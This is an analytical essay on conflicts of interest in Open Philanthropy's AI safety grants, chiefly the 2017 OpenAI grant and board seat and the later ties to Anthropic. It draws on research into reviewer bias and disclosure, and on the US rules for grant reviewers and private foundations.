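In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for AI safety research by Stanford professor Percy Liang and three graduate students. According to Open Philanthropy, two technical advisors reviewed the proposal, felt largely positive about it and told Dewey they recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy planned to consider their opinion again when deciding on a renewal. It did not name them, and the grant page has no disclosure section. Steinhardt had been a graduate student at Stanford during the MIRI review the year before, but readers cannot tell whether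 he was one of the advisors. If he was, Open Philanthropy may have known about his Stanford connection and taken it into account.

A later grant of $230,000 went to Leap Labs for research on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. In a description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, Open Philanthropy stated that it had made the grant "primarily based on the recommendation of an external technical advisor", whom it did not name. This still tells readers that somebody outside the staff largely determined the result. They would learn more if Open Philanthropy also disclosed any personal or financial tie between the advisor and the company, or stated that there was none.

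### GiveWell's public list

GiveWell, where many of Open Philanthropy's practices began, still publishes its ties. It first posted its *Relationship Disclosures* page in 2013, four years before Open Philanthropy removed most of its own disclosures, and last updated it in May 2025. The entries include names, dates and grant sums, and some concern private matters, such as an employee renting an apartment from a board member of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has funded.

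In many entries, GiveWell also states whether the person took part, which it left out in 2015. Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, became head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative in 2022. GiveWell states that it consulted him while investigating a $10.4 million grant to the initiative that year, and that he took no part in its discussions with the initiative about two later grants. Another entry concerns Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, who is on GiveWell's board. The heads of two GiveWell grantees serve on a trust that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, and she recuses herself from board decisions about those two people and their organisations.

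GiveWell's disclosures also cover its outside advisers, including the experts on its Research Council. Two council members have held senior positions at Evidence Action. They discussed GiveWell's work on water chlorination, but GiveWell states that they have stayed out of its internal discussions of grants to Evidence Action since joining the council. Other entries are less complete. Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak, also on the council, wrote the proposal for a $1.3 million grant to a research centre he directs and was GiveWell's main contact for the grant. GiveWell does not say whether he stayed out of its internal discussions.

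GiveWell and Open Philanthropy have different readers, which justifies some of the difference between them. GiveWell asks the public for donations on the strength of its research, while Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's work was aimed mainly at major philanthropists. GiveWell's page is still good evidence that a funder can publish named ties for more than ten years and continue to work with outside experts. However, its rule for those experts would have missed some ties in early AI safety, because GiveWell promises to disclose the Research Council's family, romantic and financial ties to grantees, but not their friendships.

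## What did the disclosure on the 2017 OpenAI grant cover, and what did it leave out?

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years, as general support that OpenAI could spend as it chose. This was by far Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of the period, and the grant page has one of the few relationship disclosures it kept after August 2017. Near the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

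Open Philanthropy was frank in its disclosure, naming everyone and stating the nature of each tie, while GiveWell had left two applicants unnamed in 2015. But the disclosure covers only the ties themselves, so a reader has to compare it with the rest of the page to judge whether they affected the grant.

### A seat on the board

OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for more alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

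OpenAI was then a nonprofit, but most of its work went into making AI more capable, so a funder worried about dangerous AI had to explain why it was helping. Open Philanthropy argued that leading industry labs would shape AI safety whether or not Open Philanthropy got involved, and that these labs could offer safety researchers good careers and make the subject respectable. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also argued that nobody could plan well for events ten or more years away, and that working closely with OpenAI would leave Open Philanthropy better placed to react to them.

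In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky also said that philanthropists can seldom do much for an industry lab, but that OpenAI was a nonprofit running experiments as large as an industry lab's, so Open Philanthropy "jumped at the opportunity". He said the board seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and that he was filling it for the time being.

The purpose of the grant makes the personal ties harder to assess. Outside experts could have judged a defined research project, but the value of this grant lay in how much Karnofsky could influence OpenAI, which depended partly on his relationships there. Open Philanthropy counted such relationships in the grant's favour. Early on the page, it wrote that "some informal relationships already exist" between the two organisations' people and that these would help them to communicate, but it named no one until the disclosure. The disclosure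 did not discuss whether the same relationships might also have made OpenAI look like a better partner than it was.

### The advisors' part in the choice

Open Philanthropy was looking for industry organisations explicitly working towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London lab, fitted best, a view based largely on its technical advisors' opinions. It also discussed the grant with its advisors. Two of the four advisors it had named by then worked for OpenAI.

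Open Philanthropy published all of these facts, but in three separate sections of the page and without connecting them. Readers have to work out for themselves that OpenAI's own researchers may have helped choose OpenAI. It is unclear whether they did, because Open Philanthropy did not say which advisors had given their views on the labs or on the grant.

If the opinions came mainly from Steinhardt and Olah, the conflict would be slight. Steinhardt was at Stanford. Olah had been at Google Brain the previous September, and since it was not one of the two chosen labs, he would have been ranking two other labs above his own employer. If the opinions came from Amodei and Christiano, the conflict was serious, because they would have been helping to direct $30 million to the organisation that paid them. But they could also have been the best informed, since Amodei had already worked at two other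 leading labs.

Other people in the field disputed the choice. In comments under an April 2017 essay by the blogger Ben Hoffman, one reader argued that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups older than OpenAI. Facebook's group had publicly stated that it aimed for human-level intelligence, so it seemed to meet even Open Philanthropy's requirement of explicitly working towards transformative AI. The reader thought only a contorted definition could exclude everyone but OpenAI and DeepMind. Hoffman replied that Open Philanthropy also seemed to regard DeepMind as the only other serious player. Within weeks, then, the advisors' opinion was being used as evidence in public debate, though nobody outside could tell whose opinion it was.

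OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies in the world, as the advisors and staff had expected. This is good evidence that they understood the field, and a conflicted advisor can still be right. It does not settle whether giving OpenAI money and a partner was the best response to its importance, and an employee's view of their own employer is less reliable on that question.

### Who approved the grant?

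Open Philanthropy said the grant investigator had reviewed the page but not written it, and it did not name the investigator. It also did not say who had approved the grant or whether anyone had recused themselves.

Under the procedure Toner had described a year earlier, Tuna and Karnofsky both had to approve every recommendation. The page does not show whether they followed it here or Karnofsky left the decision to Tuna. If he took part, he approved a grant that would give him a board seat at the organisation employing his housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law. If he did not, Open Philanthropy omitted a fact that would have made the grant easier to defend.

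Open Philanthropy's ordinary checks were weakest for this grant because Karnofsky, one of the two people who made them, had the ties. The other, Tuna, had her own money at stake and almost certainly knew about the ties, which her organisation was about to publish. But she would have needed technical advice to challenge the argument for the grant, and half of the named advisors worked for the grantee.

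Before deciding on the grant, Open Philanthropy's staff also visited OpenAI's office, spoke to its leaders and talked to several other organisations, including AI labs and groups focused on safety. Those conversations could have provided an independent check, but readers could not give them much weight because Open Philanthropy did not publish who took part or whether the participants favoured the grant.

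The grant also created a conflict that the disclosure did not mention. As a director, Karnofsky would owe loyalty to OpenAI, while Open Philanthropy, which he ran, would have to decide after three years whether to give OpenAI more money. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one at the end of the term, but did not say whether he would take part in them. This kind of conflict is why Coefficient Giving now discourages staff from joining grantees' boards.

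Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for the grant, published its own short page about it. The page repeats the argument for partnership and announces Karnofsky's board seat but contains no relationship disclosure.

### Hoffman's objections

Hoffman published two critical essays within weeks of the grant, and neither made much of the house or the engagement. The earlier one, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that a second leading lab made a race with DeepMind more likely. A lab that fears losing a race may skip safety checks, even if its staff care about safety. OpenAI also planned to share its results, which would help any other group trying to catch up. Even if its research had little to do with superintelligence, Hoffman thought it would draw attention away from groups working directly on the problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future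 of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and a Berkeley research centre combined, and he thought it would also take up a good deal of Karnofsky's time.

Several readers disagreed. One thought that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, especially in Asia. Another wrote that OpenAI was no longer as open as its founders had intended, largely because of safety-minded employees and now Karnofsky. A third expected other researchers to take safety more seriously if the ideas came from a lab that also did leading research, which was close to Open Philanthropy's own reasoning.

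Later in April, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant's small share of OpenAI's expected funding was a problem. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only about 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman reasoned that an organisation that hardly needs the money must be giving up a board seat for something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Donors would later see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and conclude that experts considered it a safety organisation.

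A commenter who disclosed a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organisations offered other explanations. One was that OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice anyway, and charged for the seat so that it could more easily refuse others. The commenter later said that these were guesses, not inside information. Hoffman pointed out that most of the friendly explanations implied that Open Philanthropy had misled its readers. If Open Philanthropy had only wanted to fund good research at OpenAI, it should not have written that the main benefit would come from the partnership.

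Another commenter made a better point against him, which was that the $1 billion was a pledge and OpenAI might have had much less in the bank. OpenAI's spending supports this. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $30 million in total. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered about a third of that, so the 3 per cent figure greatly understates how much the money mattered to OpenAI at the time.

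Hoffman replied that if the grant was small for OpenAI, it mainly bought an endorsement, and if it was large, it helped expand a lab he believed was making the world less safe. Open Philanthropy could defend the grant in either case only if Karnofsky's influence outweighed the downside. The dispute therefore depended on the value of that influence, which outsiders were badly placed to judge.

Hoffman also disclosed that Christiano, one of the funder's four advisors, was his former housemate, and praised him as one of the most careful and insightful thinkers on AI safety he knew. Hoffman had no stake in the grant, so their connection gives some idea of how hard it was to find a knowledgeable person without ties.

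### Would OpenAI have managed without the money?

The argument continued for years on the Effective Altruism Forum. In one thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant said they had looked through communications from 2016 and discussed the matter with Karnofsky. They thought there was practically no chance that the grant had determined whether OpenAI got started. Without it, they thought, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. The original donors might also have given more.

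By this account, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had invited Open Philanthropy to join the board without pressuring it, and OpenAI had not traded the seat for money it badly needed. It is normal for young companies to give their main investors a board seat.

A critic in the same thread replied that more money pays for more attempts, and compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive result, a lab with no other money could pay for 30 experiments from the grant and would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. A lab that could already afford 100 experiments would raise its chance from about 63 to 73 per cent. A lab with the full $1 billion would gain almost nothing, because it would already be nearly certain to succeed. The critic accepted that the effect was small if OpenAI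 had easy access to much more money.

The defender rejected the analogy after watching investors back Vicarious, another AI lab, based on its story and modest progress. Both sides accepted that the grant gave OpenAI more time, but they disagreed about what that time was worth. If the grant delayed OpenAI's for-profit arm, as the defender claimed, some people who worry about commercial pressure on AI labs might count the delay as a benefit.

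The defender's evidence is useful because it draws on private correspondence, but readers cannot check it against that correspondence. The defender was also evidently close to the funder and had consulted the person whose decision was in question.

### What did the seat achieve?

On the 2017 page, Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. A year later, Karnofsky described a looser test to Wiblin and Harris. At renewal, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was on track to do everything it could for AI safety, and if so, would be happy whether or not Open Philanthropy had contributed. He thought it inappropriate for a board member to separate his own effect from the organisation's or to describe every internal conversation.

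A director has good reasons for this discretion. But the case for the grant rested on the benefits of involvement, and OpenAI could pass the 2018 test even if the involvement had achieved nothing. The test would show whether OpenAI deserved more support, but not whether the board seat had been a good use of the first $30 million.

In 2018, Karnofsky felt optimistic and considered OpenAI's leaders genuinely committed to safety, though they had often disagreed with Open Philanthropy about what that meant. He mentioned neither the shared house nor the engagement in this part of the conversation. Wiblin had begun the episode by telling listeners that Good Ventures was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that produces the podcast.

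In the same interview, Karnofsky gave his best defense of relying on people he knew. He described his job as deciding whom to trust on which subjects, because he did not have time to understand everything himself. As in 2016, he was willing to side with a well-placed expert against the majority, so it was natural for him to listen to Amodei and Christiano about OpenAI. But if he could not check the technical substance himself, he depended more on his advisors, and it mattered more whether they had an interest in the answer.

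OpenAI did good work in the months after the grant. Karnofsky cited a joint paper with DeepMind in which people taught an AI system to do a back flip by judging its attempts, because nobody could write down a precise definition of a good one. Christiano and Amodei were among its authors, and developers later used similar methods to train chatbots. But the paper appeared about three months after the grant, and both men already worked at OpenAI, so Karnofsky's presence on the board probably contributed little to it.

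The forum defender wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time and energy on safety and governance, and that it is generally hard to establish what difference one director makes. That is a fair description of boards, but the difficulty also means that nearly all the evidence for the grant's main benefit comes from the people who took part.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch a rival company. Helen Toner, who had written Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of its grantmaking, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within days, and she left the board. Amodei and Christiano had left the company by 2021, so within seven years of the grant the people through whom Open Philanthropy might have influenced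 OpenAI had left.

### Ties after 2017

Open Philanthropy could disclose only the ties that existed in March 2017, and described Dario Amodei as a researcher. He and Daniela both later became vice-presidents at OpenAI while Karnofsky was on its board. This does not show that Karnofsky favoured them, and Dario's research record could easily explain his promotion. But a director's conflict is more serious when close family are in senior management than when his future brother-in-law is one of the researchers.

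In later forum debates, one commenter went further and compared OpenAI's treatment of the siblings to companies paying regulators' relatives to win the regulators over. Another replied that any such effort was mutual, since Open Philanthropy had openly sought influence through its board seat and through safety-minded staff. Neither offered evidence of a bargain. The comparison with regulators is also weak, because Open Philanthropy had no power over OpenAI beyond that seat and the grant.

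The conflict also became financial. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders, so the interests disclosed on Open Philanthropy's page were friendship, family and employment. After OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, its staff could have a financial stake in it. Karnofsky later disclosed that he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. Readers of the 2017 disclosure could have expected the marriage, but not that it would give him an interest in two competing AI companies.

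The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was paying too much attention to commercial products and too little to safety (Mathews and Goldman, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, *Fortune*, 2025). Their reason counts somewhat against Open Philanthropy's hopes for the partnership, since two of the people closest to Karnofsky had concluded that they could do better elsewhere.

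Moskovitz was among the investors in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He invested personally, not through Open Philanthropy, and a forum commenter called it a big stretch to find a conflict of interest for that reason. The commenter is right about the investment itself, but Moskovitz and Tuna also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, including grants to people who study the risks created by AI companies. From 2021, the organisation's main donor therefore had a stake in one of those companies. Staff might hesitate to recommend grants that could harm that company, even if Moskovitz never raised the subject.

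In a 2023 interview, according to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky reminded listeners that his wife was Anthropic's president. When he left Open Philanthropy in 2024, he wrote that it would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially because of his marriage. This was an important concession, because he had argued in 2016 that a funder should not put very high weight on avoiding conflicts. He had disclosed his marriage, but people still could not be sure how involved he was in particular decisions.

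In January 2025 he joined Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman found that the company had not announced the appointment, though it confirmed the hire when asked. He was to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and not to his wife or brother-in-law.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded that July, Karnofsky argued for working inside such a company because it can develop cheap safety measures that competitors might copy, test rules that governments might later impose and gather data on what advanced AI can do. This closely resembles Open Philanthropy's 2017 argument for a partnership with OpenAI. In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin wrote that Karnofsky's wife's position gave Karnofsky a big financial stake in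 Anthropic and made it impossible for others to see him as independent, wherever he worked.

Other staff followed the same route. Carlsmith (2025) announced his move that November in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had led the team that investigated the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, including how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic he was to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. His move is no sign of anything improper, because a small field has few employers. But staff who may later want a job at a company have some reason to stay on good terms with it, and a list of current relationships would not show that incentive.

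### Grantees' friends become donors

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and Olah, have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

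At that price the founders' shares were worth about $140 billion. *Forbes* had estimated earlier in the year that the seven held roughly equal stakes, which would put Daniela Amodei's at about $20 billion. If she kept her pledge in full, she would have about $4 billion left. The 2017 disclosure recorded her engagement to the head of a foundation granting $30 million. Nine years later, her fortune was several hundred times as large as the grant.

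The pledges may not all turn into gifts. In its filing for the stock listing, Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees who also want to give cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027.

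If the money comes, the old relationship will partly reverse. In 2017 the funder's friends worked for a grantee, and now former advisors and their colleagues could become some of the largest donors in AI safety. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), the founders' pledges, then worth about $38 billion, were nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Coefficient Giving also invites outside donors with at least $250,000 a year to contribute to its funds. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

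Karnofsky led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for independent bodies with no financial interest in the company to review its safety claims. He has recognised as a risk that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on people whose wealth is in those shares.

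Anthropic built a similar separation into its own governance. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock listing, describes a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees that can elect a majority of the company's directors. The founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

Nonprofits that might review AI companies have different rules on funding. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. Several others, including MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from the labs' employees.

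## Do experts judge work close to their own fairly, and does disclosure help?

Open Philanthropy made too few AI grants to show statistically whether its advisors favoured work like their own. Public science agencies judge tens of thousands of applications a year, and economists have used their records to measure how a reviewer's closeness to a subject affects the reviewer's judgment. Psychologists have studied disclosure in the laboratory by paying advisors to mislead people and warning those people about the conflict of interest.

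### Close reviewers on medical panels

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examines the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, where panels of working scientists score applications. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the method, which covers 93,558 applications from 36,785 scientists between 1992 and 2005. A reviewer counted as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

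To judge the panels, Li needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applicants for this type of grant had to show such strong preliminary results that they often published the proposed work even when the NIH turned them down. She therefore looked for papers the same scientist published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and used their later citations to measure quality.

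Good scientists are also cited more, so closeness could simply be a sign of merit. To separate the two, Li used the fact that permanent panel members, who serve four-year terms, have more influence than temporary members, although their scientific records are similar. She compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Any difference in their success should then come from the influence of the close reviewers.

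Her method for separating knowledge from favouritism can be written, in simplified form, as:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (quality × closeness)

Quality is measured from the average. Favouritism, captured by c, raises the chances of all close applicants, good and bad. Better knowledge, captured by d, helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. The invented numbers below illustrate the pattern.

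| Panel | Weak proposal's chance | Strong proposal's chance |
|---|---|---|
| No close reviewer | 20% | 30% |
| Close reviewer who is only better informed | 15% | 35% |
| Close reviewer who is only biased | 25% | 35% |
| Close reviewer who is both | 20% | 40% |

Li found that panels favoured applicants whose work was close to their members' own, but also judged the quality of those applicants better. In the 2013 draft, each additional close reviewer who was a permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, which is less than one percentage point because only about a quarter of applicants won grants. This was still as large as the effect of a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality, because panels responded only weakly to quality as measured by later citations. The link between quality and funding was more than 50 per cent stronger for applicants with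 a close permanent member.

On balance, reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed their favouritism. The draft estimates that treating these applicants as if they had no close reviewer would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 per cent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published paper, puts the loss at about 3 per cent. The gain from close reviewers is therefore small, and the estimate depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. If scientists cite well-connected colleagues more than their work deserves, the method will understate the bias. Li also warned that a "clubby" field can put newcomers off applying at all, an effect that a study of applicants cannot detect.

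Her draft also includes a model of when a committee should listen to a biased expert. Suppose a project must be worth 10 to beat the alternative use of the money, and the reviewer gets a private benefit of 3 from seeing work in their own area funded. The reviewer will then recommend anything in that area that seems to be worth more than 7. The committee should still follow the advice if the recommended projects are worth more than 10 on average, and ignore it if the private benefit is large enough to bring the average below 10. This is close to Karnofsky's argument for taking advice from friends, and it shows that the argument requires the funder to know roughly how large the bias is.

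### Harsher on their own subject

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, reached an apparently opposite result. They ran a real grant competition at an American medical school for ideas on diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 accomplished researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

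A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured closeness by comparing these with the keywords on each reviewer's papers. Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. The closest pairings of reviewer and proposal scored about one point lower than the most distant. This is a large gap, since the standard deviation of scores was only 1.7 points after adjusting for differences in reviewers' generosity and proposals' strength. Because reviewers were assigned at random, it is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores.

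Boudreau and colleagues thought that experts gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work because they noticed more faults in them. If experts were instead marking down competitors, they should have been hardest on the close proposals that were also new. The data showed no such pattern, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect.

Highly novel proposals also scored worse. The team measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with a little novelty but fell sharply for the most novel fifth. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel.

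The finding on novelty is less secure than the one on closeness. Nobody can assign novelty at random, and the estimate comes from only the 72 proposals submitted from within the university. It also depends heavily on statistical adjustments for topic, author and presentation. Without them, the drop was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Novel proposals may also have been worse on average.

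### Why the two studies differ

NIH panels saw applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, so a reviewer working in a similar area could speak up for an applicant they knew. In the medical school competition, reviewers scored anonymous proposals alone, so they had little opportunity to favor someone out of loyalty or to persuade colleagues.

The studies also measured different kinds of closeness. Li's reviewers had cited the applicant's work, which suggests that they respected it. A reviewer in the competition could share many keywords with a proposal and still think its approach was unlikely to succeed. The NIH applications often described nearly finished research, whereas the competition asked for early ideas, which an expert can find more reasons to doubt.

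The results are therefore compatible. Reviewers close to the work seem to notice more in both settings, and whether they are kinder or harsher probably depends on whether they know the applicant, can argue the case and share the applicant's approach. If so, Amodei's advocacy in the 2015 competition resembles the NIH setting, because applicants had sent in their CVs and he could argue for proposals with other reviewers.

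Shared methods, as well as shared topics, may affect how fairly experts judge work. In April 2025 the NIH announced a plan to reduce animal research, which included training its grant review staff on possible bias towards animal studies and adding experts on alternatives to its panels. The Physicians Committee's *Mitigating Bias Toward Animal Methods During NIH Grant Review* cites an analysis in which panels with mostly animal-based expertise funded a smaller share of projects that used other methods. The committee campaigns against animal experiments, and the finding is a correlation, so scientists with the best non-animal projects may have applied to other panels. The NIH plan is still a useful example because it changes who sits on the panels.

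### Jars of coins

If closeness to the work brings both knowledge and bias, a funder might still use the expert's advice and disclose the conflict. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment. The team recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one an estimator or an advisor. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisors examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value.

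Advisors helped estimators guess how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of those cases the estimator received a prominent note disclosing this.

| How the advisor earned money | Average advice | Excess over the advisor's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
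| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Under $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | Over $7 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4 and more than doubled the advisors' exaggeration. Estimators who were warned of the conflict would have had to subtract $4 more from the advice just to do as well as those who weren't. Cain and colleagues say that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the bias.

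Cain gives two possible reasons why the advisors exaggerated more. They may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which he calls moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

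People find it hard to ignore a number they have been given. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer in that direction. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

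The effect on listeners has held up only in part. FORRT's replication database, on its page *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, lists Sunita Sah's 2019 study as a successful direct replication of the 2011 work. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made listeners discount advice more, or that it made their estimates higher or less accurate. Disclosure may therefore neither help nor harm listeners much.

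Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the advisor was lying, whereas real advisors are often biased without meaning to be. The criticism is reasonable, but Cain was defending his own finding and so had an intellectual conflict. Reputation might also restrain advisors who deal with the same people for years. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisors in a coin-jar market a reputation to protect and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can worsen bias, though disclosure may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

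These findings count more against internal disclosure than against public disclosure on grant pages. The estimators in the experiment acted on the advice they received, as Tuna and Karnofsky did when they approved a grant. Telling the approvers about a tie was one of Karnofsky's main safeguards, and the coin experiments suggest that the approvers would have corrected for it too little. Public disclosure also lets outsiders count ties across many grants and ask for a different reviewer, which the experiments did not test.

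The comparison is also loose because the students could earn money by misleading each other and would never meet again. Open Philanthropy's advisors were Karnofsky's friends and cared about the same cause, so they seem much less likely to have exaggerated deliberately. They more plausibly had an honest preference for familiar methods, which disclosing a friendship would not reveal.

### What public funders and the law require

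The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, and the NIH define particular relationships that can disqualify a reviewer. US tax rules for private foundations, such as Good Ventures, are instead meant mainly to stop the people who control a charity's money from enriching themselves.

| Tie | NSF reviewers | NIH reviewers | Tax law on private foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
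| Close family | Potentially disqualifying | Disqualifying if the relative has an interest in the application | Bars most financial dealings with donors, managers and certain relatives |
| Recent co-author | Potentially disqualifying for 48 months | Treated as a professional associate for three years | No rule |
| Doctoral supervisor or student | Potentially disqualifying with no time limit | Covered for three years after they last worked together | No rule |
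| Close friend | Reviewer should declare a friendship that might affect judgment, or seem to | Only under a general test of whether a reasonable person would doubt the reviewer's impartiality | No rule |
| Same research approach | No specific rule | No specific rule, though a long scientific feud can count | No rule |

At the NSF, a reviewer reports any tie and staff decide what to do. An NIH reviewer with a conflict normally leaves the room while the panel discusses the application. These rules are workable because both agencies can usually find another qualified scientist.

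The tax rules on "self-dealing" cover a foundation's major donors, its managers, and their spouses, parents, children and other direct descendants, but not their siblings. An insider who breaks the rules owes a tax of 10 per cent of the sum involved for each year until the deal is undone. The rules allow reasonable pay for an insider's professional services. Donor-advised funds, which paid for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended, have a similar ban on benefits to donors and their relatives.

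The law does not normally treat an outside advisor without power over a foundation's money as an insider. It also does not bar a foundation from funding a charity because a friend of its staff works there, or require it to publish the friendship. A private foundation must state a recipient's relationship to its managers or major donors in its annual tax return only when the recipient is an individual. Open Philanthropy's disclosures before August 2017 went well beyond these requirements.

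The NSF's rules would have been very restrictive in early AI safety. Amodei and Christiano could not have reviewed an application from OpenAI while they worked there. All four advisors co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, so a 48-month rule would have kept them from judging each other's proposals until June 2020. Steinhardt's December 2019 grant fell within that period, though it is not known whether any of the other three advised on it.

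Yet the same rules would have allowed an advisor to judge a stranger's proposal that used the advisor's favourite method or a competing one. Agencies have good reason to allow this, since Li found that reviewers who know a subject well are worth having. The usual protection against bias is a large, varied panel where reviewers from rival schools can challenge each other.

### Four advisors from one community

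The evidence tentatively suggests that advisors to a funder like Open Philanthropy would have been best at telling strong proposals from weak ones in machine learning, the field they knew. They would probably have somewhat favored applicants whose work they already respected, especially in open discussion. They might have been stricter when scoring anonymous proposals on their own topics, and may have undervalued very unusual ones. The 2016 review of MIRI partly fits these predictions, since Christiano was both the advisor closest to MIRI's work and the most optimistic about it, but a single case is weak evidence.

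Asking four people instead of one would have helped less than it seems, because averaging their judgments reduces errors that differ from person to person but not errors they share. If four judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of 4 / (1 + 3r) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6 judges. Nobody has measured the correlation among Open Philanthropy's advisors, but they shared friends, a paper and in some cases an employer, so it was probably well above zero.

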